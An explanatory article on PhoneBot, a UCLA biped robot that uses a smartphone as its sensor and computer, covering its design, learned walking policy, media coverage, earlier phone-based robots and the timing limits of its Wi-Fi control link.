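# PhoneBot, the UCLA walking robot that runs on a smartphone

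## What PhoneBot is and what a walking robot needs

PhoneBot is a small two-legged robot that uses an Android smartphone as its camera, motion sensor and main computer. Ruochen Hou, Quanyou Wang, Daniel Koh and Dennis Hong built it at the Robotics and Mechanisms Laboratory (RoMeLa) of the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA), and described it in a paper dated 6 October 2026. The robot is 48 cm tall and weighs 1.8 kg, including the phone and battery. It has 13 motors, six in each leg and one that turns the phone, which serves as the torso.

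A biped is a robot that walks on two legs. A humanoid is a robot with a broadly human body plan. Hou, Wang and colleagues (2026) call their robot a humanoid in *PhoneBot*, although it has no arms.

The UCLA team claims three contributions. The first is a cheap design that anyone may copy, at about $400 without the phone, which replaces separate sensors and a separate computer. The second is a method for training the robot to walk that accounts for how weak its motors are and adds a mirrored copy of each movement to the training data, so that the robot does not lean on one leg. The third is an Android app, tested on four phones, that runs the walking controller, vision and conversation with people.

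### Sensing, computing and moving

A person standing still sways constantly and corrects the sway without noticing. A small biped also has to keep correcting its balance, but it has less time to do so because a body topples sooner when its mass sits lower. A pencil balanced upright on a palm falls sooner than a broom for the same reason. For a weight on top of a thin rod, a small tilt grows by a factor of about 2.7 in every interval of √(h/g), where h is the height of the weight and g is the acceleration of gravity. If h is 28 cm, the standing height that Hou and colleagues set for PhoneBot's body, the interval is 0.17 seconds. It is nearly twice as long for an adult, whose centre of mass is about a metre above the ground.

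Any walking robot therefore has to repeat a short cycle many times a second. Sensors measure the body's tilt, its rotation speed and the angle of each joint. A computer works out where each joint should go next, and motors move the joints there. PhoneBot's computer issues new joint positions 50 times a second. In the 20 milliseconds between updates, the tilt of the imaginary rod grows by about 12 percent, which the next cycle can still correct. After ten missed cycles, the tilt would be more than three times as large. A slow or irregular connection can therefore make a biped fall even when its computer is fast enough.

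UCLA Magazine's *I, Robot* (2025), an article on Hong's robots, uses "degree of freedom" to mean each independent way in which a robot can shift or rotate. A door has one, because it can only swing on its hinge. PhoneBot has 13, with three at each hip, one at each knee, two at each ankle and one at the waist.

A servo drives each of these joints. It holds a motor, gears, a position sensor and a small controller in one case. It receives a target angle and runs its motor until the joint reaches that angle.

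Torque, or turning force, measures how hard a servo can turn the joint. It is force multiplied by distance from the axis, which is why a long spanner loosens a tight nut more easily than a short one. One newton-metre (N·m) is roughly the torque needed to hold up a 100-gram apple at the end of a one-metre stick. PhoneBot's servos reach 1.4 N·m at stall, when something holds the motor still, and give less the faster they turn. At most, one servo could hold the robot's whole weight about 8 cm out from the joint. Hou and colleagues write that the low torque limits what the robot can carry and how vigorously it can move.

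Phones already sense tilt. To rotate the picture when someone turns the phone on its side, a phone uses its accelerometer, which measures acceleration, including the pull of gravity, and so shows which way is down. A gyroscope measures how fast the phone rotates. Together, the two sensors form an inertial measurement unit (IMU). Every footfall jolts the accelerometer, and the gyroscope's small errors add up over time, so software combines their readings. PhoneBot's phone sits rigidly on the robot's trunk, so it measures the trunk's tilt.

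The work divides between the parts as follows.

| Job | Part of the system that does it |
|---|---|
| Measure tilt and rotation | Phone (IMU) |
| Measure the joint angles | Servos |
| Work out the next joint positions | Phone (processor) |
| Pass those positions to the servos | Single-board computer in the body |
| Turn the joints | Servos |
| Detect and follow people | Phone (camera and processor) |
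| Turn speech into text and compose a reply | Separate laptop |
| Show status and take commands by touch | Phone (screen) |

The servos provide motors that can lift the legs and sensors in the joints, both of which the phone lacks. The single-board computer, a small circuit board with its own processor, receives the phone's commands over Wi-Fi and forwards them to the servos. The laptop is needed only for spoken conversation, so the robot can still walk and follow someone without it.

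### How a controller learns to walk

Engineers have often derived a walking robot's steps from the equations of motion of its body. Hou and colleagues instead trained a policy, a neural network that turns sensor readings into joint commands. In each cycle, PhoneBot's walking policy takes in 52 numbers, including the tilt, the joint angles and the speed the user requested. It returns 13 numbers, one for each servo.

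Reinforcement learning adjusts such a network by trial and error, using a numerical score called the reward, so nobody writes a rule for when to bend the knee. A child learns to ride a bicycle in a similar way, by wobbling and finding out what keeps it upright. PhoneBot's reward rises when the robot moves at the requested speed and drops when a foot slides along the ground.

Learning to walk by trial and error takes a great many attempts. The training curves that Hou and colleagues published run to 150 million control cycles. At 50 cycles a second, one physical robot would need about 35 days of nonstop walking, including falls. They instead trained in simulation, using a computer model of the robot and the floor, where falls cause no damage and many copies of the robot can train at once.

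A policy trained only in simulation then has to be transferred to a physical robot, a step called sim-to-real transfer. If the simulated servos are stronger than the real ones, the policy learns to rely on movements that the real servos cannot make, and it performs badly on the robot. PhoneBot's weak motors therefore affect the training method as well as the choice of parts.

Simultaneous localization and mapping (SLAM) means building a map of an unfamiliar place while tracking one's own position on it. PhoneBot's app does this with ARCore, a Google software package that combines the phone's camera images with its IMU readings. Walking does not depend on SLAM or the camera, because the walking policy receives no images. A phone that cannot run ARCore may therefore still be able to make the robot walk.

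### The laboratory

Hong is a professor of mechanical and aerospace engineering and had run RoMeLa at UCLA for 11 years by December 2025, when UCLA Magazine put the laboratory's collection at more than 50 robots. The one most similar to PhoneBot is BRUCE, a small biped that RoMeLa developed with the company Westwood Robotics and presented in 2022. BRUCE is 70 cm tall and weighs 4.8 kg. Its designers wanted quick, dynamic movement, so they gave it light legs and a different kind of motor. The laboratory also has ARTEMIS, a humanoid that walked at 2.5 metres per second in 2023, faster than any humanoid before it. Hong told the magazine that machines of this type often fall over. He was also a little uneasy about AI models in robotics, which he called a "black box" because engineers know that they work but aren't quite sure how. PhoneBot takes this newer approach, since its walking comes entirely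 from a trained network.

### Press coverage in October 2026

News outlets in at least five languages reported on the robot between 12 and 20 October, and several presented it as a way to reuse an old phone. Kardoudi (2026), in *Biped bot uses your old, dusty phone for brains*, wrote for the technology site New Atlas about a phone gathering dust in a drawer. New Atlas labelled the article's lead picture "AI-generated image based on the real PhoneBot". Life.ru's Russian article *Селфи-палка уходит в прошлое* ("The selfie stick is becoming a thing of the past", 2026) also opens with an illustration, which the editors made with ChatGPT. The Polish magazine CHIP published pictures credited to the laboratory with Gabiś's (2026) *Ten niewielki robot może używać starego smartfona, jako własny mózg*, which describes Hou, Wang and Koh as students working under Hong.

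The old phone that Hou and colleagues tested was an Honor 9 from 2017, for which they give no second-hand price. The phones they tested at around $50 were models from 2024 and 2025. Some headlines combined these into an old $50 phone, which the team did not test. Udinmwen's (2026) TechRadar article, *UCLA researchers built a $400 humanoid robot around cheap phone technology*, has a second headline about "an old $50 Android smartphone brain". Monitor's Slovenian report, *Robot, ki ga poganja star telefon za 50 evrov*, also has an old 50-euro phone in its title.

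Hou and colleagues trained the robot to rise from sitting and from lying face down. InternetUA's Ukrainian report *Бюджетний Android замість "мозку"* (2026) makes a smaller mistake when it says the robot gets up after falling on its back.

*Media Monitor* (2026), a short summary on the site Newsroom America of coverage in the newsletter The Rundown Robotics, was the most sober account. It reported that the robot has no arms, was trained only on flat ground and needs a laptop for speech.

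Much of this coverage was second-hand. Gabiś worked from New Atlas, Life.ru from the Daily Mail, and InternetUA from the news agency RBC-Ukraine. Agreement between these articles on a height or a price does not confirm it, because they all repeat the same figures, which Hou and colleagues supplied.

### Four questions for the evidence

The headlines about PhoneBot amount to "a $400 robot that walks with an old phone for a brain." That description makes several claims, and each needs its own evidence.

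A high score in simulation makes it more likely that the physical robot will walk, but the policy still has to work with real gears, a real floor and a wireless connection. Trials that recorded how far the robot went, how fast, and how often it fell would show whether it walks.

Whether an old phone is powerful enough depends on the job. Running the walking policy, recognising people in camera images and mapping a room put very different loads on the processor, so a phone may manage some of these tasks and fail at another. Even if the processor can handle the load, commands may reach the servos late, and a walking robot can topple in a fraction of a second.

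PhoneBot might be inexpensive even with an ordinary computer, because a robot without arms needs fewer motors and weak motors cost less than strong ones. To tell whether using a phone saves money, one would need to know the cost of the camera, IMU and computer it replaces.

Hou and colleagues write that they have released both the hardware design and the software, and Monitor also reported that the code and plans are public. This makes it possible for others to build a copy, but only a working robot built outside the laboratory can show whether the plans are complete enough for a school or a hobbyist to follow.

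## Earlier robots that used a phone as their computer

People have used mobile phones as computers for robots since at least 2009, mostly for wheeled robots and occasionally for legged ones. Many of these robots were toys or hobby projects, and their makers published few measurements. OpenBot, a wheeled robot from 2020, is the best tested of them and the only earlier phone robot that Hou and colleagues cite.

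### Hobby and consumer machines

Cellbots, begun in 2010, was a group of hobbyists who wrote free software for controlling existing robots from an Android phone. The phone could be mounted on a Lego Mindstorms kit, a ready-made wheeled base or a home-built vehicle. In *Smartphone Based Robotics* (2013), Oros and Krichmar put the cost at $30 to $300 but gave no performance figures. Their survey still listed the project's website in November 2013. How the project ended is unclear.

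Romo was a small, $150 tracked robot with a dock for an iPhone. The phone followed faces with its camera, and the owner could also drive the robot from another Apple device. According to Contrary Research, Keller Rinaudo Cliffton founded Romo's maker, Romotive, in 2011 and co-founded the drone-delivery company Zipline in 2014. Sequoia Capital's *Zipline’s Stratospheric Strategy to Drop the World in Your Backyard* quotes him as dating the first work on Zipline to 2013, so he gave Romo his full attention for only about two years.

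Oros and Krichmar, of the University of California, Irvine, also built their own phone robot from a remote-controlled car. The robot cost $350 without the phone. A small interface board passed the phone's commands to the car's motor and steering. They reported that a neural network on the phone fully controlled the car during an outdoor foraging task.

Sharp (2016) built the phone into the robot. Its RoBoHoN, which went on sale in Japan in May 2016, was an Android phone shaped like a small person. It could make calls and walk on two legs. It was 19.5 cm tall, weighed 390 g and ran on a Snapdragon 400, an ordinary phone processor. It had 13 servos, the same number as PhoneBot, but it also had arms. Brueck (2016), in *Your Next Phone Could Be a Dancing Robot With Arms and Legs*, gave the price as about $1,800. Sharp also charged monthly fees, and speech recognition required the basic plan.

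RoBoHoN contained an accelerometer and a gyroscope, but Sharp did not say in its announcement whether the robot used them to stay upright. A light robot with large feet can walk by replaying stored movements, without measuring its tilt. Sharp also gave no walking speed or count of falls, so RoBoHoN shows that phone hardware can run a small biped, but not how well the robot walked.

Sharp later offered several versions of RoBoHoN, including a "Lite" model that appears in an undated Sharp catalogue. In August 2025, the same development team introduced Poketomo, a smaller talking companion that is 12 cm tall and modelled on a meerkat. In the announcement, Sharp (2025) looked back on nine years of RoBoHoN and its users. Sharp (2026) then announced a second Poketomo character for December 2026.

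### Mr. Rashid and the claim to be first

Two years after RoBoHoN went on sale, *Smartphone-based Home Robotics* (Jibawi, Said et al., 2018) stated that nobody had used a smartphone as the main computer of a humanoid. The paper's robot, Mr. Rashid, stood in the lobby of a housing office in Dubai and helped visitors fill in forms by voice. It was 166 cm tall and could not walk. Its 13 servos moved the arms, head and torso above a 7 kg wooden base.

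The robot's main computer was a tablet, a 2013 iPad Air, which ran the conversation and chose the gestures. An iPhone 6 Plus displayed the robot's eyes, tracked the visitor's face and detected the wake word, the phrase that made the robot start listening. Both devices connected through a Wi-Fi router to a Raspberry Pi, a single-board computer that drove the servos.

The robot used an iPhone as a second device because the iPad was too slow when it listened for the wake word and ran the conversation at the same time. Responses took more than 300 milliseconds, and the robot seemed sluggish. Moving wake-word detection to the iPhone cut the average response time to 105 milliseconds but added about $1,000 to the cost. Other robots that run several tasks on one phone may have the same problem, even if the phone can handle each task quickly enough alone.

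Jibawi and colleagues also claimed a threefold cost reduction. They put Mr. Rashid's hardware at about $6,800 and compared it with Pepper, a commercial humanoid that cost about $20,000. But Pepper could move around and ran for about 12 hours on its battery, while Mr. Rashid had to stay plugged in. Pepper also had 20 degrees of freedom. By their figures, the difference per degree of freedom was twofold, about $500 for Mr. Rashid against $1,000 for Pepper. The $20,000 also appears to be Pepper's selling price, which has to cover more than parts. And since they did not price Mr. Rashid with an ordinary computer inside, it is unclear from the comparison how much of the saving came from the phone and tablet.

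RoBoHoN, which Sharp sold as a humanoid and which ran on Android and a phone processor, contradicts the claim to be first. RoBoHoN was arguably a phone with limbs, whereas Jibawi and colleagues put separate consumer devices into a robot body, but a football team at the University of Manitoba had already done that in 2009. In *Humanoid Robots*, Baltes, Liu and Anderson described three small humanoids, Storm, Rogue and Beast, each with a Nokia 5500 mobile phone that they called its "brain". The claim holds only if the Nokia doesn't count as a smartphone, and even then Mr. Rashid's main computer was a tablet.

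The Manitoba robots are also closer to PhoneBot than Mr. Rashid, because they had legs and used the phone for balance. The phone found the ball and the goals in its camera images and decided what the robot should do. It sent commands over an infrared link to a microcontroller, a very simple computer on a chip, which played back stored movements. The software also used the phone's accelerometer readings to correct the robot's posture. Baltes and colleagues did not report how much these corrections helped.

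They reported that the phone took about two seconds to process an image with their first method and about 200 milliseconds with a faster one. Storm's centre of gravity was 18.5 cm above the ground. When a weight is balanced on a thin rod of that height, a small tilt grows more than fourfold in 200 milliseconds. Camera images processed at that rate could guide where the robot walked, but they came too slowly to keep it standing.

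### OpenBot

In *OpenBot* (2020), Intel researchers Müller and Koltun presented a four-wheeled body for an Android phone and tested it with ten different phones. The parts cost $50 for one robot, or $30 per robot for someone building five. The three batteries cost $15 and the four motors with their tyres $14. The body weighs 0.7 kg, reaches 1.5 metres per second and takes 23 hours to print on a consumer 3D printer.

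A USB cable connects the phone to an Arduino Nano, an $8 microcontroller board. The phone runs each camera image through a neural network and works out separate throttle settings for the left and right wheels. The difference between the two settings steers the robot. The Arduino turns the settings into electrical pulses for the motors and sends the phone the wheel speed, the battery voltage and a sonar estimate of the free space ahead.

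Müller and Koltun described computing on the phone as a major difference from earlier work. They wrote that the Irvine car streamed its data to a computer for processing. That description fits the same laboratory's earlier $200 car better than its $350 car, which ran its network on the phone.

#### Following a person

In the first experiment, the robot followed a person from an office to a coffee machine and back, a route with four left turns and four right turns. The phone detected people in each image and steered the robot to keep the most clearly detected one in the centre. Müller and Koltun ran three trials per phone with each of two detectors, an older and a newer version of the same kind of network. They limited each phone to one processor thread, so the results understate what the phones could do.

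The five fastest phones completed every run, at 11 to 33 images (frames) per second. The other five were slower.

| Phone | Price | Older detector: frames per second | Older detector: share of route covered | Newer detector: frames per second | Newer detector: share of route covered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Huawei P30 Lite | $220 | 9 | 100% | 11 | 99% |
| Xiaomi Note 8 | $170 | 9 | 100% | 11 | 100% |
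| Xiaomi Poco F1 | $290 | 8 | 98% | 12 | 100% |
| Samsung Note 8 | $300 | 6 | 58% | 10 | 100% |
| Nokia 2.2 | $120 | 4 | 37% | 5 | 50% |

VentureBeat reported that the Nokia 2.2 followed a person about half the time and that recent mid-range phones ran at 10 frames per second or more. Both statements come from the paper's summary and are true only of the newer detector. With the older one, the mid-range phones ran at 8 or 9 frames per second, which was still enough for nearly every run. "Half the time" also overstates the Nokia's performance, because it covered half the route on average before it missed a turn or hit something, and it never reached the end.

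With a Samsung Note 8, a flagship phone from 2017, the robot completed 58 percent of the route using the older detector and all of it using the newer one, which ran at 10 frames per second instead of 6. The newer detector may also have recognised people more reliably, so the higher frame rate may not explain the whole improvement.

#### Driving through corridors

For the second experiment, Müller and Koltun trained a driving policy, a network that turns a camera image and an instruction such as "turn left at the next intersection" into the two throttle settings. The network learned by imitating a person who drove the robot with a game controller for about 30 minutes. During the drive, the software occasionally disturbed the steering so that the recordings also showed how to recover from mistakes.

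Each phone did three trials of six 10-metre corridor segments, or 18 segments in all. On the Xiaomi Mi 9, the phone that had recorded the training data, the robot completed 89 percent of the segments with the new network, running at 47 frames per second. It completed 83 percent with PilotNet, an existing driving network about seven times as large. The difference is only one segment, so the result is weak evidence that the new network drives better, but much stronger evidence that a small network can do about as well as a large one.

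The same policy then ran on eight phones that had contributed no training data. The success rate ranged from 67 percent on the Samsung Note 8, the slowest at 19 frames per second, to 94 percent on a Huawei P30 Pro, which ran at 51. Müller and Koltun attributed the differences mainly to processing power and camera position. They left the Nokia 2.2 out of this comparison because it ran at only 10 frames per second, although they judged its driving similar to that of the other phones.

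The robot bodies also differed, and most pulled to one side because of cheap motors and imprecise assembly. On a harder route, a policy trained on one body swayed and sometimes hit the surroundings when Müller and Koltun moved it to another body. A policy trained on three bodies had no collisions on that route and completed 83 percent of the segments, compared with 75 percent for the policy trained on one. PhoneBot's inexpensive servos could cause similar problems, with less room for error.

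### Why legs demand more than wheels

Müller and Koltun expected their approach to extend to robot arms, aircraft and boats. They did not mention legged robots, which have problems that a four-wheeled car avoids, such as balancing under extra weight. Baltes and Anderson (2010), in *Complex AI on small embedded systems*, pointed out that a wheeled robot can easily carry computers and batteries, but a humanoid has more trouble balancing with any significant load. This was an argument for using phones, which pack a computer, sensors and a battery into a small case.

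The timing of commands also matters more for PhoneBot than for OpenBot. At five frames per second and full speed, OpenBot travels 30 cm between images. It may miss a turn or bump into a chair, but it stays upright. For PhoneBot, the same fifth of a second is ten missed control cycles, enough for a small tilt to more than triple. A wrong command can be as bad as a late one. OpenBot can correct a poor steering command at the next image, but a biped that puts its foot in the wrong place may already be falling by then.

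PhoneBot also uses the phone's motion sensor (IMU) differently from OpenBot. OpenBot's app can record IMU readings, but both of its networks steer from camera images alone, so a badly placed phone slightly changes the camera's view of the corridor. In PhoneBot, the IMU is part of the balance loop, so an error in its readings affects every step. If the phone sat in its mount at an angle of 3 degrees and nobody corrected for it, the robot could treat a 3-degree lean as upright. At PhoneBot's standing height of 28 cm, that shifts the body by about 1.5 cm.

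OpenBot's results are most useful to designers of bipeds as evidence of how fast phone processors can run a neural network. The driving network took 19 to 32 milliseconds per image on the four phones for which Müller and Koltun published times, and PhoneBot needs a new set of joint positions every 20 milliseconds. Those phones could still be fast enough for walking, because PhoneBot's walking policy takes only 52 numbers as input, compared with about 74,000 in each image the driving network processes.

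The experiments provide less evidence about the rest of the balance loop. Müller and Koltun compared phones with different cameras, but their driving tests could not compare the phones' motion sensors because the networks did not use them. They also checked each phone's temperature and closed other apps before a run, since a hot or busy phone slows down. OpenBot's commands travelled through a cable, whereas PhoneBot's go over Wi-Fi, where delays are harder to predict.

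The earlier phone-based robots with legs were RoBoHoN and the Manitoba football robots, so it is hard to call PhoneBot the first biped to use a phone as its computer. But RoBoHoN's owner could not swap its built-in phone for another model, and the Manitoba robots replayed stored movements instead of running a trained walking policy. Neither Sharp nor Baltes and colleagues reported how far their robots walked or how often they fell.

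## The body, the phone and the connection between them

PhoneBot is 483 mm tall, 183 mm wide and 125 mm deep. It weighs 1.8 kg, and its 13 servos, at 57.2 g each, make up about 40 percent of that. Twelve of the servos are in the legs.

### The joints

Each leg has six joints in a row from hip to foot. Engineers name a joint's movement by its axis: yaw turns left and right, pitch tips forward and back, and roll tips sideways.

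| Joint | What it does when the robot walks |
|---|---|
| Hip yaw | Points the foot left or right, to steer |
| Hip roll | Moves the leg sideways and shifts the body over the standing foot |
| Hip pitch | Swings the leg forward and back |
| Knee pitch | Bends the leg, to lift the foot or lower the body |
| Ankle pitch | Tips the toes up or down, to keep the sole flat as the leg swings |
| Ankle roll | Tips the foot sideways, to keep the sole flat as the body leans |
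| Torso yaw | Turns the phone, and so the camera |

Most joints can turn 90 degrees either way. The hip pitch joints reach 123 degrees in one direction, so the thigh can fold up towards the body. Hou and colleagues added this range for deep crouches, long forward leg swings and getting up from the floor.

The torso joint lets the camera follow a person while the feet stay where they are. A second trained network, the heading policy, aims the camera. When the person is more than 55 degrees to one side of the hips, the robot starts stepping to turn toward them, and it stops when the angle falls below 30 degrees. With a single limit, someone standing near that angle could make the robot start and stop repeatedly. According to a summary in Udinmwen's article, PhoneBot tracks people without rotating its feet, but this is true only up to the 55-degree limit. The torso joint cannot tip the phone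 up or down, so the robot has to lean its whole body back with its legs to look up at an adult's face.

### The servo

All 13 joints use the same servo, the ROBOTIS DYNAMIXEL XL430-W250. Its motor turns 258.5 times for each turn of the joint, which trades speed for torque. At 11.1 volts, the servo has a stall torque of 1.4 N·m and turns at 57 revolutions per minute with no load. At that speed, a joint moves about 7 degrees in one 20-millisecond control cycle. If the policy commands a larger change, the joint will not reach the target position before the next command is due.

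ROBOTIS cautions that stall torque is a momentary maximum. Real performance is usually closer to the lower values that the company measures under a gradually rising load. Hou and colleagues allowed for this in simulation by limiting the torque that the servo can use to accelerate a joint to 0.93 N·m.

At 9 volts, the servo's stall torque drops to 1.0 N·m, enough to hold the robot's weight less than 6 cm out from the joint instead of 8 cm, so a robot that walks well on a full battery may struggle on a nearly empty one. With the factory settings, the servo also switches its motor off at 72 °C or under a lasting overload, and it needs a restart before it will move again. If a knee servo shut off mid-step, the leg would give way.

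The position sensor in each servo divides a full turn into 4,096 positions about 0.09 degrees apart. Between the phone's commands, the servo keeps driving towards the last target it received.

### One control cycle

The cycle begins with the app collecting the 52 numbers that the walking policy needs.

| Input | How many numbers | Where they come from |
|---|---|---|
| Speed of rotation | 3 | Phone's gyroscope |
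| Direction of gravity | 3 | Phone's IMU |
| Requested speed forward, sideways and turning | 3 | User |
| Joint angles | 13 | Servos |
| Joint speeds | 13 | Servos |
| The policy's previous output | 13 | App |
| Timing of each foot's stride | 4 | App |

The single-board computer sends the angles and speeds of the joints to the phone over Wi-Fi. TensorFlow Lite, Google's software for running trained networks on phones, then runs the policy on the 52 numbers. The policy outputs 13 corrections to the robot's normal standing pose, one for each joint. The app sends the corrected angles back over Wi-Fi, the board passes them on by cable, and the servos turn. If the user requests a speed near zero, the app freezes the stride timing, so the same policy makes the robot stand still.

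ROBOTIS ships the servos set to communicate at 57,600 bits per second, which is too slow for the robot's 20-millisecond cycle. At that rate, sending the 13 target angles over the cable takes 9 milliseconds and reading back 13 measured angles takes another 9. The addresses and error checks sent with them bring the total to more than 20 milliseconds. Anyone building the robot has to choose a faster setting, and the servos support rates up to 4.5 million bits per second.

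### Why the phone does not resend a lost command

The target angles travel by UDP (User Datagram Protocol), one of the two common ways of sending data over a network. The other, TCP, numbers its packets, waits for confirmation that they arrived, resends any that are missing and holds back later packets until the gap is filled. This suits a document, where every character has to arrive. UDP sends each packet once, without confirmation. For *Measurement and Analysis of UDP Traffic over Wi-Fi and GPRS* (2017), researchers had to write their own test program to measure how long UDP packets from a phone took to travel.

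An old command is of little use to a walking robot. By the time the phone could notice that a set of target angles was missing and resend it, the robot would have moved and the policy would have computed a newer set. The resent angles would pull the legs towards a posture that suited an earlier moment. *Networked Humanoid Intelligence* (2026), a survey of communication between humanoids, likewise notes that resending an old packet can be worse than dropping it in time-critical control. UDP is also common in robotics. ROS 2, a widely used software framework for robots, sends its messages over UDP, according to *Probabilistic Latency Analysis of the Data Distribution Service in ROS 2* (2025).

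A lost packet causes a small inconsistency because the policy takes its own previous output as an input, but the servos never received those angles. The joint angles measured in the next cycle show the legs' actual positions, so the error should be brief if only one packet is lost.

Wi-Fi itself resends a transmission if the receiving device doesn't confirm it. The device sends this confirmation by radio almost at once. In the networks tested for *A Software Platform for Testing Multi-Link Operation in Industrial Wi-Fi Networks* (2024), the confirmation came after a pause of 16 microseconds and lasted 44 microseconds. Poor reception may therefore delay PhoneBot's commands before any are lost.

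### What runs on the phone and what does not

The phone provides PhoneBot's vision but only part of its sensing and processing, although New Atlas, in the page summary of Kardoudi's article, described the robot as using an old smartphone for its "sensors, vision, and processing power." Of the 52 inputs to the walking policy, 26 come from sensors in the servos and 6 from the phone's IMU. The phone does by far the heaviest computing, but the robot has 14 other processors, one in each servo and one on the board, and conversation requires another computer as well.

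| Device | What it runs |
|---|---|
| Phone | Policies for walking, standing up and aiming the camera (TensorFlow Lite); detection of objects and human poses (ML Kit and MediaPipe); SLAM (ARCore); sound recording and speech output (Piper); touchscreen controls |
| Single-board computer | Passing target angles to the servos and joint readings to the phone; exchanging gamepad inputs with the phone |
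| Separate laptop | Speech recognition (whisper.cpp); connection to a language model |

ML Kit and MediaPipe are Google software packages that find objects and people in images, and the phone runs them itself.

When someone asks PhoneBot a question, the phone records it and sends the audio over Wi-Fi to the laptop. There, whisper.cpp, a program that runs OpenAI's speech recognition model Whisper on ordinary computers, turns it into text. A large language model generates a reply, and the phone speaks it using Piper, a free speech synthesiser.

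Hou and colleagues write that the laptop runs the language model, but they also store an API key, a password for an online service, on the laptop. They keep it out of the Android app because anyone who downloaded the app might extract it. Its use suggests that the model itself runs on a company's servers and that conversation needs an internet connection as well as the laptop. The team hopes to move a suitable language model onto the phone later.

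A slow reply from the laptop causes an awkward pause but does not make the robot fall. However, the speech recordings share the phone's Wi-Fi with the balance commands. The target angles take about 20,000 bits per second, assuming four bytes per angle, while uncompressed speech takes roughly ten times as much.

### Wi-Fi instead of a cable

The phone has no electrical connection to the rest of the robot. Hou and colleagues write that they chose this to avoid the hardware limitations of wired connections, which they do not list, and to let different phone models work. Wi-Fi helps with compatibility because practically every Android phone has it, whereas sockets differ between phones. One disadvantage is that the robot cannot charge the phone, so the user has to keep two batteries charged.

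A cable could have connected PhoneBot's phone to its body. OpenBot, the wheeled phone robot, uses one, and so did a two-legged robot from the Swiss company Seeberger Robotics & Design. In *Smartphone-controlled humanoid robot*, Claire (2013) described how an Android phone controlled that robot's 24 servos over USB. The robot was one of the early phone-controlled bipeds, along with RoBoHoN and the Manitoba football robots, but Claire's short post gives no walking results.

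The closest published comparison of cable and Wi-Fi links comes from *SLIM* (2025), which describes a four-legged robot that carries an arm. Its walking policy also ran at 50 cycles a second, but on a laptop that sent commands to the robot. *SLIM* reports a network delay of about 0.2 milliseconds by cable and 5 milliseconds over Wi-Fi, though the Wi-Fi delay sometimes jumped to 100 milliseconds. The researchers judged that unacceptable for controlling the motors and used the cable. They noted that better Wi-Fi hardware, or running the walking policy on the robot itself, could also have solved the problem.

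A steady delay of 5 milliseconds would hardly affect PhoneBot. In that time, the tilt of a thin rod with its weight at the robot's standing height grows by about 3 percent. Over 100 milliseconds, or five control cycles, it grows by about 80 percent. PhoneBot has different radios from the *SLIM* robot, so its connection may perform better or worse. Its packets also have to travel both ways, first carrying the joint readings and then the target angles, and each packet crosses the air twice if it goes through a router.

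Wi-Fi delays vary because nearby devices share a channel, and each may start sending only when it senses that the channel is idle. *BLADE* (2026), a study of Wi-Fi for video games streamed over the internet, found much longer worst-case delays on 5 GHz Wi-Fi than on wired connections, and traced video stalls in crowded places to competition for the channel. Newer Wi-Fi equipment had not removed the problem.

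Even rare delays matter because PhoneBot depends on a constant stream of packets. Its phone sends 50 sets of target angles a second, so a delay that affects one packet in 10,000 would occur about every three minutes. Hou and colleagues intend the robot for education, and Wi-Fi is much harder to keep reliable in a classroom with several PhoneBots and 30 pupils' phones than in a quiet laboratory.

### How much delay a walking robot can tolerate

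The textbook *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* (2026) defines latency as the whole time from a sensor reading to the moment the resulting command takes effect, and jitter as the variation in that time. Many simulators pause the simulated world while the policy computes, so every command appears to take effect immediately. The textbook recommends measuring latency and jitter on the physical robot and reproducing them in training.

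*Booster Gym* (2025), which presents a training method for a humanoid, measured a delay of 9 to 12 milliseconds between sending a command from the robot's own computer and seeing the joint begin to move. It then trained the policy with random delays of 0 to 20 milliseconds. Even with no wireless link, about half of a PhoneBot cycle can pass before a joint responds.

Policies can learn to cope with longer delays. *Embedding Classical Balance Control Principles in Reinforcement Learning for Humanoid Recovery* (2026) describes training the humanoid H1-2 with delays of 10 to 40 milliseconds. But H1-2 is about as tall as an adult, and a body of that height topples roughly half as fast as PhoneBot. By that measure, a 40-millisecond delay for H1-2 is comparable to about 20 milliseconds for PhoneBot. The delay also stayed the same throughout each training episode, so the policy was not trained on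 sudden jumps in delay.

The strictest delay limits come from simulations of a humanoid with 37 degrees of freedom for *Enabling Remote Whole-Body Control with 5G Edge Computing* (2020). According to *Networked Humanoid Intelligence*, when a remote computer did all the control, the robot could balance with a constant delay of up to 40 milliseconds but could walk only if the delay was no more than 3 milliseconds. When a simpler controller on the robot corrected the remote computer's last instructions, the limits rose to 90 milliseconds for balancing and 25 for walking. PhoneBot's link might well exceed 3 milliseconds, but that limit applies to a different kind of control. PhoneBot's servos correct their own angles between commands, so part of its control is already local. But they do not measure the body's tilt and can only hold or approach the angles they were given.

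*Learning-based Hierarchical Control* (2024) tested a legged robot on six kinds of terrain and found that delayed sensor readings barely affected it on flat ground, but that it fell on difficult terrain with a delay of 30 milliseconds. PhoneBot trained only on flat ground. Its makers plan to add uneven ground, which could make the Wi-Fi link a bigger problem.

The effect of delay also depends on how the robot walks. *LoComposition* (2026) tested two policies for the same four-legged robot in simulation, with and without 20 milliseconds of added delay. One policy always kept at least one foot on the ground, and the delay raised its typical speed error from 0.19 to 0.26 metres per second. The other had all four feet in the air about a quarter of the time. It was slightly more accurate without the delay, but its error rose from 0.17 to 0.47 with it. Good results in a simulation without delay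 are therefore weak evidence that a policy will work well over Wi-Fi.

Hou and colleagues included some delay in training, since they list it among the disturbances they switched off for a later test, but they do not give its size. They also do not report the Wi-Fi link's latency or packet loss rate. The physical robot walked using this link, so the usual delay must be tolerable, but it is unknown how often a long delay makes the robot fall.

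### The timing of the phone's motion sensor

A phone's IMU can add delay before any packet leaves the phone. *Distributed network of smartphone sensors* (2025) reports that one model's gyroscope, sold as taking 400 readings a second, took only 50, and the phone repeated each value to fill the gaps. Another model, the Fairphone 4, did deliver 400.

Hou and colleagues list the IMU at 200 readings a second in their tests of four phones. A gyroscope that took only 50 new readings a second would be a poor match for PhoneBot. Its readings could be almost 20 milliseconds old when the policy used them, and because the sensor and the app aren't synchronized, the policy might sometimes receive the same reading twice. An app can receive 200 values a second even from a slow gyroscope, so a builder using another phone model would need to check how often the values change.

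Irregular timing between readings is a smaller concern. *A Side-channel Analysis of Sensor Multiplexing for Covert Channels and Application Profiling* (2021) reported timing variations of at most 5 percent for the gyroscopes of three phones. At 200 readings a second, a 5 percent variation is a quarter of a millisecond.

### If the connection drops

Hou and colleagues do not describe what PhoneBot does when it loses its Wi-Fi connection. If the board stopped forwarding commands, the servos would hold their last target angles. The robot would probably stay up if standing with both feet on the floor, but in the middle of a step it would freeze with one foot in the air.

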